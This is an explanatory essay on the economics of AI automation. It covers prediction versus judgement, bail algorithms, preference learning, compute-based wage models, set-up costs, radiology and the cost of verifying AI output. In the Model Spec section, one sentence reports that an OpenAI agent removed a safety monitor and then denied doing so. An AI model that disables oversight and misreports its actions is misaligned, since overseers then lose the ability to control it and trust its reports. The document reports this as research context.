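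There is also little direct evidence on how the skills differ. Agrawal and colleagues found only one study that came close to measuring them separately, a 2024 experiment by Roldán-Monés in which some university debaters got an AI tool. The tool made weaker debaters clearer and stronger debaters more credible and better at refutation. That fits the idea that AI replaces skill in execution and increases the value of judgement, though the debate scores were not designed to separate execution from judgement.

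Their examples of successful full automation include financial fraud detection, which required only minimal, stable judgement. The bank in their 2019 paper needed people to find out what its mistakes cost, but could then apply the answer to millions of payments.

### Judges, bail and aims the algorithm was not given

Bail decisions are a good test of this division because the law makes them depend heavily on a prediction. After an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. For *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on past New York City cases to predict what defendants would do if released. The study's main measure of "crime" is failure to appear in court, because the law there required judges to consider that risk.

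Comparing the algorithm with the judges is difficult because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues used the fact that courts assign cases to judges almost at random, and that some judges are stricter than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80 of a similar 100. The algorithm ranks the lenient judge's 90 by risk, and the researchers treat the riskiest 10 as jailed. That leaves 80 released, the same number as the strict judge released, and the researchers know how all of them behaved. If fewer of these 80 miss court than of the strict judge's 80, the algorithm's selection was better.

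In a simulation that used the algorithm to choose whom to release, crime fell by up to 24.7 percent with no change in the number of people jailed. Alternatively, the number jailed fell by up to 41.9 percent with no increase in crime.

These two figures illustrate the model's distinction. The algorithm can show what a city could achieve, but not whether the city should take the gain as fewer crimes, fewer people in jail or a mix of both. That choice depends on how bad a month in jail is compared with a missed hearing, and records of past defendants don't contain that comparison.

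Judges may also have aims that the algorithm was not given. A judge might release a risky defendant who is the only carer of a small child, and the comparison would count this as a bad prediction. Judges might also care mainly about violent crime or racial inequality, so a policy that reduced missed hearings could still be worse by their standards. Kleinberg and colleagues tested these last two aims and found that the algorithm reduced every category of crime, including violent crime, and that the city could have these gains while also reducing racial disparities in jailing. They could not measure whether judges were trying to keep a "risky" defendant at home to care for a child.

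The economist Ashesh Rambachan later asked which judges' choices are hard to explain by unusual aims alone. Courthouse News reports his estimate that at least 20 percent of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. For those judges, part of the algorithm's advantage is better prediction. Because the estimate is a minimum, some of the other 80 percent may make such mistakes too.

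### Outcomes that nobody could predict

The group of unpredictable cases may be large when the outcomes concern people's lives. The Fragile Families Challenge, whose results Matthew Salganik and colleagues published in 2020, used a long-running study of more than 4,000 American families with children born around 2000. The organisers gave 160 teams thousands of facts about each family, collected between the child's birth and age nine, and told them what had happened to half of the families by the time the child was 15. The teams had to predict six outcomes for the rest, including the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted, and whether it was short of money for basics such as food and rent.

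The organisers scored predictions on a scale where 0 meant no better than guessing the average for everyone and 1 meant perfect. The best entries scored only about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. They were barely better than a simple benchmark model that used four variables the organisers had chosen based on earlier research.

The teams worked in 2017, and newer methods might predict somewhat better. But many different methods failed in similar ways, which suggests that the data lacked much of what determined the outcomes. A weak prediction can still be useful. In the bail study, an algorithm could improve decisions by identifying the riskiest defendants, without accurately predicting what most people would do.

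A claimant's capacity for work several years from now may be about as hard to predict as a teenager's grades. A person might not predict it better than a formula, since specialists have rarely beaten formulas. If so, the office would have little reason to pay officials for long-range forecasts and more reason to think carefully about its default.

### Weizenbaum's distinction between deciding and choosing

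In the economic model, people determine the payoffs because machines could not yet do so. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that some of this work should stay with people even if machines could do it.

Weizenbaum had written ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements into questions. He was disturbed when people confided in it, and more so when psychiatrists suggested that such programs might treat patients. In the book he distinguished deciding, a calculation that a machine can do once it has a goal and a procedure, from choosing, which requires judgement about which goals are worth having. He thought this judgement came from living a human life, with its attachments and losses. A bank's software can decide to refuse a payment, but on this view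 only people can choose how much inconvenience to honest customers is acceptable.

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and answered "nothing". Weizenbaum found the question offensive. He thought that however many facts programmers supplied, a machine's understanding of human problems would always be foreign to ours, and that computers should not be given tasks that call for wisdom.

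Weizenbaum combines two claims. One is that machines cannot learn what people value, which evidence could disprove. The other is that people ought to make certain choices themselves, and no improvement in machines could refute that. He never specified exactly which choices the second claim should cover, and it needs that limit. Few people would insist on deciding for themselves how bad a refused card payment is, but many would want a human being to decide how a court weighs a defendant's liberty.

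### Learning payoffs from what people do

A machine could learn payoffs by observing choices. If a bank's staff refuse payments whenever the chance of fraud exceeds 5 percent, the formula for the threshold implies that they consider approving a fraud 19 times as bad as refusing an honest payment. Nobody has to ask the staff for this ratio, and they may not know it.

The weakness of this method is that choices reflect beliefs as well as values. Suppose the staff think the chance of fraud is 10 percent when it is really 5. They then consider an approved fraud only nine times as bad, and a machine that assumes their beliefs are accurate will learn the wrong payoffs. Similarly, in bail decisions, if a fifth or more of judges misjudge risk, an algorithm that infers their values from their rulings will treat some of their mistakes as values.

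Developers of language models reduce this problem by showing people finished answers and asking which they prefer, so that the people have less to predict. A common formula, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns the comparisons into payoffs:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u_A − u_B)))

where u_A and u_B are the payoffs of the two answers. If people prefer A 73 percent of the time, its payoff is higher by 1. A program adjusts the payoffs until they fit thousands of such comparisons, and then estimates payoffs for answers that nobody has compared.

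In August 2025 OpenAI described a related exercise in which people ranked four answers to each of at least five prompts where the ideal behaviour might be subjective. Participants also explained their rankings and wrote their own criteria, and OpenAI used the results to propose changes to the rules for its models. So the 2019 assumption that only people can supply payoffs no longer holds in its simple form. People still provide the rankings, explanations and criteria, but they need not judge each new case. Catalini, Hui and Wu argue that the human share of judgement shrinks as more of it is measured.

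### Judgement where instructions run out

Those rules are the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI updated it in October 2026, and *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. In the economic model's terms, OpenAI wants its models to handle some of the middle group.

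The Spec also limits this delegation. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about a user who may regret sending an angry email. The model may point this out and help the user reflect, but if it expects the user to change their mind, it should not act as if they already had. On this view, even a perfect forecast of someone's choice would not replace the choice. This is close to Weizenbaum's position, although OpenAI is willing to delegate far more than he was.

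The Spec describes what OpenAI wants from its models, which is weak evidence of what they can do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI admitted its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. Mowshowitz adds that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they teach a model little about hard cases. The Spec's five organising values, which include minimising harm and supporting human agency, often conflict, and listing them does not determine how much of one to give up for another.

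### Unknown values and disputed values

Payoffs can be hard to find for two reasons. Sometimes nobody has yet worked out what people want or how much an outcome would hurt them. For example, the bank doesn't know what refusing an honest customer costs it, but surveys, experiments or complaints could reveal this. In other cases people know what they value but disagree with each other, and more data will measure their disagreement more accurately without ending it.

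In the benefits office example, a claimants' group might think that refusing a valid claim is 20 times as bad as paying an invalid one, while a taxpayers' group might think it only twice as bad. By the same reasoning as for card payments, the first group would grant any claim with more than a 4.8 percent chance of being valid, and the second would require more than 33 percent. The two groups could agree that a claim has a 20 percent chance of being valid and still disagree about whether to grant it.

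Learning from comparisons can hide such a dispute. If 73 percent of answers favour A, everyone may prefer it slightly, or 73 percent of people may always prefer it while the rest always object. The Bradley–Terry formula gives A the same score in both cases. An office could average the two groups' ratios instead, but any average gives each person a weight, and people can dispute the weights. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can satisfy all of a short list of reasonable conditions, so a better algorithm cannot get around this limit.

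Societies settle disputed values through procedures such as elections and legislative votes, which people may accept even when they lose. If a legislature fixes the ratio at ten to one, a program can apply it to every claim whose chance of being valid has been estimated, and more consistently than a hundred officials who each use their own ratio. Disputed values are therefore a much stronger reason for people to set the rule than for people to handle each case.

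However, legislatures often avoid setting the number. For example, they grant benefits to people who cannot "reasonably" be expected to work, because members who disagree about the ratio can all vote for that wording. Officials and tribunals then settle the disagreement claim by claim. A program needs a threshold, so automating those rulings would force someone to choose the number the legislature left out.

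## When automating a task is not worth its cost

If a legislature chose that number, a program could apply it to every benefit claim. But the office might still keep its officials, because the program could cost more than they do. Simon argued in 1960 that employers should use scarce machine time where it saves the most human work, even if machines are faster at everything. Restrepo applies this idea to an economy in which machines can do all work, and works out which work they would do.

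### The price of an hour of machine work

Restrepo's basic equation treats human and machine work as interchangeable:

X = L + Q/α

where

- X is the amount of one kind of work that gets done, measured in hours of human work;
- L is the number of hours people spend on it;
- Q is the amount of compute that machines use for it;
- α (alpha) is the compute a machine needs to match one hour of human work.

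If 1,000 units of compute do as much work on appeals as an official does in an hour, then 10 hours of officials' time and 5,000 units of compute give the office 15 hours' worth of appeals work.

The cost of using compute for a task is the value it could have produced in another use. Suppose a task needs 1,000 units an hour, and each unit could produce $0.05 of value elsewhere. An hour of machine work then costs $50, so the task stays with people as long as they will do it for less than $50 an hour. If a better algorithm needs only 600 units, this wage limit falls to $30. The limit also falls when compute becomes more plentiful and an extra unit is worth less elsewhere. In Restrepo's model, however, that value levels off above zero, so the wage limit never reaches zero.

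The $50 limit also caps wages, because an employer who can get an hour of work from a machine for $50 will not pay a person more. In the long run, people who do the same work as machines earn exactly what the compute to replace them would cost. People whose work is never automated earn less than that, because at a higher wage their employers would switch to machines.

Total wages would still be at least as high as in an economy that never had such machines. If they were lower, workers could set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before. But in the model, compute keeps growing and wages do not, so almost all income eventually goes to the owners of compute.

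### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Whether wages reach the limit depends on how valuable the work becomes as the economy grows. Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if output can grow without bound only when the amount of that work, or the value of an extra hour of it, also grows without bound. Work is supplementary if output can keep growing while both stay bounded.

Suppose a fixed number of people maintain power lines, and a machine could do the same work for $50 an hour. As the rest of the economy grows, it needs more power, so the value of an hour's maintenance rises from $30 to $50, and machines start doing it too. The value of an hour of garden design might rise from $30 to $35 and stay there, because people can manage without more of it. A machine could design gardens for $50 an hour, but nobody would pay that much. Restrepo's main result is that machines eventually take on all bottleneck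 work, like the power line maintenance, while some supplementary work, like the garden design, may still be done only by people.

Machines can "take on" bottleneck work without fully automating it. People may continue to do the work beside them at the $50 wage, but growth no longer depends on those people. Autor explains the change by looking at what one more worker adds to output. Before the change, human work multiplies with compute, so the worker's contribution grows as fast as the economy. Afterwards, human work and compute add together, and the worker contributes a fixed amount equal to the compute saved. This explains the title *We Won't be Missed*. Restrepo writes that if half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in the model's distant future output would barely fall.

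If compute is scarce, people can keep doing a task long after machines become able to do it. For each group of workers, machines first take over the tasks that need the least compute, and wages change gradually. If compute is plentiful and only the algorithms are missing, employers automate each task as soon as somebody works out how, and the people who did it may suddenly lose income.

Restrepo's possible examples of bottleneck work include producing energy, advancing science, making decisions and policing, while those of supplementary work include crafts, literature, customer support and judicial work. Classifying judicial work as supplementary is debatable. Benefit appeals fit the definition of supplementary work fairly well, since their number depends more on how many people fall ill than on how much the economy produces. Commercial courts fit it less well, because a larger economy produces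 more contracts and more disputes about them. Courts are also hard to separate from policing, which Restrepo lists as possible bottleneck work.

In Restrepo's model, supplementary work, which growth does not depend on, can also be automated. People keep this work only if a machine would cost more than the pay they would accept. If a language model could read an appeal file and write a sound ruling for a dollar's worth of compute, machines would do that work. Restrepo's model therefore gives only weak support to the idea that judges will keep their work for economic reasons.

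### Objections and an extension to physical work

In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that enough compute can replace every kind of work. They give the example of professional sport, where the audience pays to watch people struggle. They add that this matters little for growth, which requires machines to do only a sufficient set of tasks.

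Thompson and colleagues object more fundamentally to Restrepo's production function, which assumes that doubling both labour and compute doubles output. That would be false if something else needed for growth, such as rare minerals, ran short. The same function describes what people want, but people spend differently as they get richer, for example by buying more health care and education. Work that looks supplementary today could therefore become more valuable. Thompson and colleagues also question the gain to workers, because Restrepo compares the future with an economy that has no compute. Today's workers already use computers, and they might lose from the move to that future.

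The model also assumes that compute grows without limit. According to figures that Thompson and colleagues reproduce, microprocessor performance improved by 52 percent a year between 1994 and 2003 but by only 4 percent a year between 2015 and 2018. Better algorithms can make up for slower progress in chips. Between 2014 and 2023, they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, while more efficient hardware contributed a factor of 45. If both kinds of progress slowed, people could keep doing many tasks that machines were able to do.

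Physical work may stay with people longer than office work. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that things people do without effort, such as picking up a cup, often require far more computation than logic or arithmetic. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) gives an example in which an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much compute as an hour of cognitive work. In that example, compute grows at about 22 percent a year, and machines can supply all the cognitive work after 11.5 years and all the physical work after 92.

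These dates mean little in themselves, because the example covers only about 500,000 full-time workers and seems to treat an estimate of the world's AI computing per second as a yearly total. But the gap between the dates depends only on the cost difference and the growth rate. With steady growth, even a ten-million-fold difference in cost leads to a delay of only about 80 years.

People will keep essential physical work permanently only if compute stops growing or some essential task needs an infinite amount of it. Bara shows that labour could then keep a constant share of income. Bara says that Restrepo assumes every task needs the same amount of compute to automate, but this amount, α, already varies between tasks in Restrepo's model. They differ over whether any essential task needs infinite compute, which Bara assumes but does not demonstrate.

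### Set-up costs and scale

Restrepo's α is a running cost, which rises and falls with the amount of work. Many AI systems also cost money before they do any work, because somebody has to collect data, adapt a model and connect it to the employer's other systems. This cost is the same whether the system handles a hundred cases or a million.

*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg et al., 2024) gives the example of a small bakery whose five bakers each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6 percent of their time checking ingredient quality. A camera and a trained model could do the checking, but the bakery would save only about $14,000 a year, far less than the system would cost.

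The system might be worth its cost in a larger bakery. Each baker's checking time costs $2,880 a year, so a system that cost $100,000 a year would pay for itself in a bakery with at least 35 bakers. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, written by some of the same researchers, calls this threshold the minimum viable scale. A hundred small bakeries could also share one system. If the total cost stayed the same, each would pay $1,000 a year and save $14,000.

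The researchers applied this reasoning to 414 tasks in the American economy that computer vision might do. Work worth automating accounted for only 23 percent of the pay for these tasks. Even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. If AI suppliers sold one system to a whole industry at competitive prices, that share of pay would rise from 23 percent to as much as 88 percent.

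These estimates are now mainly of historical interest. They used 2022 wages and assumed that each employer needed a customised vision system, whereas general-purpose models can now interpret many images without special training. Brookings also found that the share of work worth automating rises steadily only if costs fall exponentially. Computing prices have been falling exponentially, so this is less of an obstacle than it may seem.

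*AI and Scale* (Lashkari, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent estimate that includes this fall in price. Its model separates the cost of training a vision system from the cost of running it, and is fitted to American data from 2023. It projects that 23 percent of firms, with 60 percent of all employment, will have automated some vision work by 2035. The match with the earlier study's 23 percent is a coincidence, since that figure was a share of pay. The firms that automate have a larger share of employment because large firms can spread the training cost over more work. Scale explains about 63 percent of the variation between tasks in how well AI competes with people on cost. The March 2026 draft of the paper put this at roughly three quarters, so the exact figure depends on modelling choices.

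In a survey of businesses reported by Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, cost was among the least common reasons for not adopting AI. About half of the non-adopters said AI did not suit their type of work, more than a third worried about privacy or security, and roughly a third lacked staff with the right skills. Cost could still be part of the explanation, because a baker who says that AI doesn't suit the work may mean that no affordable product does it. But the answers suggest that few firms get as far as comparing the price of AI with what they pay in wages.

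### The last few percent

The set-up cost also depends on how accurate the system has to be. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* estimates the cost of greater accuracy from experiments on vision models. Each improvement takes a larger increase in data, computing and model size than the one before, so going from good to nearly perfect accuracy can cost far more than reaching good accuracy.

A hypothetical example shows why an employer might automate only part of a task. A firm pays people $1 million a year to do the task. A $10,000 system would do 90 percent of the work and leave the rest to people. Each time the firm halves the share left to people, the system's cost rises eightfold.

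| Work left to people | Cost of the system | Total cost for one firm | Total cost for 100 firms sharing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10,000 | $110,000 | $10.01 million |
| 5% | $80,000 | $130,000 | $5.08 million |
| 2.5% | $640,000 | $665,000 | $3.14 million |
| 1.25% | $5.12 million | $5.13 million | $6.37 million |

The single firm does best with the cheapest system, while a hundred firms that share the cost do best with one that leaves 2.5 percent of the work to people. A single firm would make the same choice if systems cost a hundredth as much. Cheaper or more widely shared AI therefore reduces the human part of the task, but in this example removing that part completely is never worth the cost.

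The paper's estimates follow the same pattern. They cover 420 vision tasks and draw on a survey that asked 3,778 experts how accurate the work has to be. For firms acting alone, about 11 percent of the pay for these tasks goes to work worth automating, and most of the saving comes from partial automation. When many firms share a system, those that adopt it usually automate most of the task and leave a small part to people.

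The paper concludes that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement, both during the transition and in the long run. Whether it is cheapest depends on how many errors the employer can accept. If customers tolerate an error rate of 2.5 percent, the sharing firms in the example automate the task fully. The benefits office could probably accept that error rate when sorting incoming post, but not when refusing claims.

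A national benefits office, like the hundred firms, can spread the cost of a system over a very large number of similar claims. High set-up costs are more likely to keep people doing the work in a small town's housing office, or on the national office's rarest types of claim.

### When one weak step spoils the rest

The discussion so far has treated each task's cost and saving separately. Gans and Goldfarb's O-ring model multiplies the qualities of the tasks together, so the value of doing one task well depends on how well people or machines do the others.

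Suppose a process has ten steps and produces $100 of value if every step is perfect. Machines do nine of the steps with a quality of 0.95 each. On the last step a person also achieves 0.95, while the available machine achieves only 0.80. The person's advantage is worth

0.95⁹ × (0.95 − 0.80) ≈ 0.095

of the maximum output, or about $9.50 per case. If the nine machines improve to 0.99, the same advantage is worth

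0.99⁹ × (0.95 − 0.80) ≈ 0.137

or about $13.70. If the person costs $12 more per case than the machine, the employer should automate the last step in the first situation and keep the person in the second. Neither the person nor the machine on that step has changed. Better machines elsewhere have raised the cost of a mistake at the end, because there is now more good work for it to spoil. To replace the person, a machine needs a quality of about 0.76 in the first situation and 0.82 in the second.

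If software made the benefits office's record checks nearly perfect, for example, poor assessment of conflicting medical reports would be the main reason for wrong decisions, and the office would gain more from a skilled official. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that partial automation can raise workers' income for this reason. Imas points out that it can still reduce the number of jobs. If each official can handle ten times as many claims and the number of claims stays the same, the office needs far fewer officials.

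### Why automation can come in jumps

The quality of the person's work is fixed in the ten-step example, but in Gans and Goldfarb's full model it rises as machines free up the person's time. Imas calls this the focus effect. The gain from a second machine can therefore depend on whether the employer has already bought the first.

Suppose a worker divides six hours a day among three tasks, each hour on a task adds 0.5 to its quality, and output is the product of the three qualities. With two hours on each task, every quality is 1, so output is 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, which sells for $100. A machine that does one task at a quality of 1.5 costs $280 a day. With one machine, the worker can spend three hours on each of the other two tasks and raise them to 1.5 as well, so output rises to 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4. With two machines, the worker spends all six hours on the last task and raises its quality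 to 3, so output is 1.5 × 1.5 × 3, or 6.75.

| Daily revenue minus machine costs | Machine quality 1.4 | Machine quality 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No machines | $100 | $100 |
| One machine | $35 | $57.50 |
| Two machines | $28 | $115 |

The worker's wage is the same in every row, so it doesn't affect the choice. The employer buys no machines at a quality of 1.4 and two at 1.5. One machine is not the best choice at any quality in between, so a small, steady improvement takes the workplace from no automation to two thirds of its tasks. Anyone who tested the machines on one task at a time would have concluded they weren't worth buying.

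Automating the last task in a job also saves more in wages than automating the earlier ones, because an employer who automates two of a worker's three tasks still has to pay the worker. Imas imagines a $10 million investment that automates one task. If the job includes 19 other tasks that only people can do, the employer still needs someone to do them. If the automated task was the last one that needed a person, the employer saves the entire wage. Employers therefore have more reason to automate jobs with few tasks, such as long-distance truck driving, than jobs with many, such as management consulting. A reader commenting on Imas's essay concluded that office workers may become more valuable with each task they lose, until the last one is automated.

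Learning can also delay the gains from automation. *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, assumes that doing one task makes a worker better at related ones. Machines that can do only a few of the related tasks then add little or nothing to output, because workers keep doing those tasks by hand to stay good at the rest. An official might keep reading wage records, for example, because this makes it easier to spot an odd medical report. Once machines can do all the related tasks, nobody needs the practice, and output rises much more.

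*Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) suggests that jumps are not the norm. Handing over a case creates extra work, because whoever receives it has to reconstruct what has already happened. This gives employers a reason to keep several tasks in one job. In Gans's model, steady technological change mostly alters the content of jobs gradually. Sudden reorganisation happens when the number of separate jobs changes, or when machines get standard connections that make it easy to pass work in and out. Demirer and colleagues also predict jumps, but attribute them to the order of the steps rather than to how workers spend their time.

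No one has yet tested any of these theories directly in a way that could separate the focus effect from other causes of sudden change, such as a new manager or a fall in software prices.

### Weak links in a whole economy

Economists use similar reasoning for the economy as a whole, where the tasks that machines cannot yet do act as weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives a mathematical example: computers can invert a matrix extremely fast, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, ask how much output would rise if machines did some set of tasks with infinite productivity. Their answer is that output is multiplied by

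(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where s is the share of total costs that those tasks account for, and σ (sigma) measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Software is about 2 percent of American output, so with σ at 0.5 infinitely productive software would raise output by only about 2 percent. Doing the same for all cognitive work, at a third of output, would add 50 percent with σ at 0.5, less than a fifth at the paper's preferred value of 0.3, and more than 200 percent at 0.75. The result therefore depends heavily on σ. The formula also leaves out any gain from moving the freed workers to other tasks.

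In the same framework, if people must always do just 5 percent of tasks, output stays finite even when machines do the rest infinitely well, and growth eventually slows to the rate at which people improve. Almost all income then goes to labour. Restrepo reaches the opposite result because he assumes that machines can do every essential task at some finite cost, while in this case Jones and Tonetti assume that they cannot.

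### What happened to radiologists

Radiology, the branch of medicine that interprets scans, is the best-known test of these ideas. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years.

He was right about some of the work. In *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, Mousa describes CheXNet, a free model released in 2017 that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of qualified radiologists. But his advice about training was wrong. Mousa reports that demand for radiologists is at an all-time high, and Arvind Narayanan wrote in June 2025 that their workforce was growing. The newsletter *Faster, Please!* reports that the radiology staff at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, grew even as the department adopted more than 250 algorithms.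 By 2026 American regulators had approved more than 870 AI tools for radiology, which Imas still described as helping radiologists, not replacing them.

At the Mayo Clinic, algorithms measure kidneys and flag blood clots, while people make the final diagnosis. More generally, Imas lists complex cases, conversations with patients and clinical judgement as the work doctors keep. This matches the O-ring model, in which automating some tasks makes the remaining ones more valuable. Demand may have helped too, since doctors may order more scans if AI makes each one cheaper to interpret.

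Narayanan suggests instead that the idea of a job as a bundle of tasks may be incomplete, because he knows of no identified task at which radiologists beat AI. He suspects most people would deny that their own job could be automated by splitting it into well-defined tasks and automating each one. They find the idea more plausible for other people's jobs because they know less about them. If he is right, a list of a radiologist's tasks leaves out part of the work, such as noticing that a doctor has ordered the wrong scan.

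A simpler explanation is that patients may not legally use AI in place of a human radiologist, as West (2025) points out in *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs*. Hospitals would still need radiologists even if software could do the entire job for a dollar, so radiology is weak evidence for any purely economic theory. It shows that excellent performance on individual tasks need not reduce employment, but not how many radiologists would keep their jobs if the law changed. A country that allowed software to report on routine chest X-rays without a radiologist would provide a much better test.

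## Checking the output: tasks that are easy to automate and hard to verify

A country that let software report on chest X-rays would also need to find out whether the reports were right. A biopsy would show this within days for some patients, but for others nobody would know until the patient fell ill years later. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the cost of checking machines' work will increasingly determine where people can use them safely. They point out that the first AI products to spread widely were chatbots, image generators and tools for writing short pieces of code, whose output a user can judge in seconds.

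### The cost to automate and the cost to verify

Their model gives each task two costs. The cost to automate it is

c_A = H / (K_C × (A + K_IP))

where

- H is the task's information entropy, which is roughly how much someone would have to measure to do it well;
- K_C is the amount of compute available;
- A is public knowledge;
- K_IP is proprietary knowledge, such as a company's own records.

The cost to verify the result is

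c_H = w × t_fb / S_nm

where

- w is the wage of the expert who checks it;
- t_fb is the feedback latency, meaning the time until events show whether the output was right;
- S_nm is the expert's stock of experience.

An employer gains from automating a task when c_A is below the wage, and can afford to check the output when c_H is below a budget, B. These two thresholds divide tasks into four zones.

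| | Checking is within budget | Checking is over budget |
|---|---|---|
| Machine costs less than the wage | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Machine costs more than the wage | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

A plumbing repair might belong in the artisan zone, because robots are expensive but anyone can see whether the pipe still leaks. Calming a family feud might belong in the tacit zone.

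Suppose the wage is 100, the checking budget is 50 and the expert has 5 units of experience. Compute is 2, public knowledge is 3 and proprietary knowledge is 1, so the denominator of the first formula is 8. If a coding task has an entropy of 40 and a test that passes or fails within seconds, it costs 5 to automate and almost nothing to check, so it is in the safe zone. If a decision has an entropy of 400 and its outcome takes four years to appear, it costs 50 to automate, which is still half the wage. But checking it costs 100 × 4 / 5, or 80, which exceeds the checking budget, so it is in the runaway risk zone.

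Doubling the compute would cut the cost of automating the decision to 25, but checking it would still cost 80. The check would fit the budget only if the expert had more than 8 units of experience or the outcome appeared in less than two and a half years.

Catalini and colleagues multiply the wage by the waiting time because the expert remains responsible for the decision until the outcome is known. The employer has to pay for this, even though the expert can review the decision in an afternoon and then do something else. So c_H is closer to an insurance premium than to a labour cost. If nobody holds the expert responsible, the formula overstates what the employer will pay.

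It is less certain that experience makes checking easier. Catalini and colleagues assume that experts can foresee a slow outcome without waiting for it, but experience made little difference in the studies of specialists' predictions that Grove and Meehl reviewed. One likely reason is that people learn little from their decisions when they rarely find out how those decisions turned out. If so, experience helps least with checking where feedback is slowest.

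### Why the gap may widen

Catalini and colleagues call the share of tasks worth automating m_A and the share that people can afford to check m_H. They call the difference, m_A − m_H, the "measurability gap" and expect it to grow because compute can increase without any obvious limit, while checking depends on experts' time and experience. For example, a manager who can recognise good work from one AI agent cannot do so for a hundred agents working at once.

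They also expect automation to reduce experience. In the simplest version of the model, experience settles at

S_nm = (T_m + T_sim) / d

where T_m is the share of time people spend on routine work, T_sim is the share they spend on deliberate practice, and d is the rate at which experience fades. If people spend 40 percent of their time on routine work and 10 percent on practice, and d is 0.1, experience settles at 5. If machines take over half of the routine work, it falls to 3. Checking a decision with a two-year outcome then costs 67 instead of 40, so the decision moves from the safe zone into the risky one. This is the same loss of training that Ide's model describes, but here it weakens the people who are supposed to check the machines.

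The employer could hire a more experienced checker, but scarce experts are expensive. If someone with 8 units of experience charges 170, checking the four-year decision costs 85, more than the less experienced checker would cost. Experts' corrections also become training data, which makes the next task cheaper to automate.

The gap is an imperfect measure of risk. Suppose machines can cheaply do 60 percent of tasks and people can afford to check 60 percent, but only 40 percent are in both groups. The gap is zero, but 20 percent of all tasks are cheap to automate and too expensive to check. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and say the risk comes from those tasks. They don't estimate how much of today's economy is in each zone, so the widening gap is a prediction of the model and not a measured trend.

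### Why firms may skip the check

An employer that cannot afford to check a machine's decisions could leave the work to people. Whether it does depends on who pays for the mistakes. Suppose a person makes the four-year decision for 100 and gets it badly wrong 2 percent of the time, while a machine does it for 50 and gets it badly wrong 10 percent of the time. A check costs 80 and catches every such mistake, and each uncaught mistake causes 1,000 in damage.

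| Expected cost to the firm | Firm pays a fifth of the damage | Firm pays all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine, unchecked | 70 | 150 |
| Machine, checked | 130 | 130 |
| Person | 104 | 120 |

A firm that pays for a fifth of the damage will use the machine without checking its output, although this costs society the most. A firm that pays for all the damage will keep the person. But if checking cost less than 70, even this firm would replace the person with a machine and check its output. Making firms pay for damage therefore creates demand for checking, but it protects human work only while checking is expensive.

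People are more tempted to skip the check when results are slow to arrive. Catalini and colleagues say that success on slow tasks is "dangerously easy to fake", because early figures can look good long before the real result is known. They imagine a teaching system that raises pupils' satisfaction by giving them the answers, which leaves them less able to solve problems alone. They also cite Zillow Offers, which used an algorithm to value the homes it bought. The algorithm overvalued homes as the market shifted, and the business collapsed in 2021. Zillow bore much of the loss itself, so the case shows the danger of slow feedback more clearly than the danger of passing losses to others.

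### One check for a whole chain

Firms can also save on checking by linking AI steps into the chains that Demirer and colleagues describe, where a person checks only the last output. If any step in the chain fails, the AI has to try the whole chain again. The expected human time is

t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

where t is the time a person needs to request and check one attempt, and each q is the chance that the AI gets that step right.

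Suppose a job has three steps, and requesting and checking any AI output takes 10 minutes. The AI succeeds 95 percent of the time on the first and third steps and 80 percent of the time on the second. A person needs an hour for each of the outer steps but only 5 minutes for the middle one. On its own, the middle step should go to the person, because the AI would take an average of 10 / 0.8, or 12.5 minutes, counting retries. If the person does the middle step and the AI does the other two, the outer steps take about 10.5 minutes each and the whole job takes about 26. If the AI does all three steps as a chain, the job takes 10 / (0.95 × 0.8 × 0.95), or about 14 minutes. The middle step should therefore go to the AI, even though the person does it better. The chain would still be faster if the person could do the middle step instantly, because dividing the job requires two checks.

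The order of the steps matters for the same reason. Demirer and colleagues compare two jobs in which half the steps are easy for AI and half are nearly impossible. Each step takes a person five units of time, and each AI output takes one unit to manage. With ten steps, the job takes 30 units if easy and hard steps alternate. It takes 26 if the easy steps come first, because one check then covers all five.

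These savings depend on the strong assumption that the person at the end can always tell whether the whole chain succeeded. Suppose instead that the check misses a tenth of failures. In the three-step example, about 3.7 percent of the results the person accepts from the full chain will be wrong, compared with about 1 percent if the person does the middle step perfectly and checks the other two separately. A data scientist who reads only the final report may find it clear and well argued without noticing that the AI used the wrong year's sales figures.

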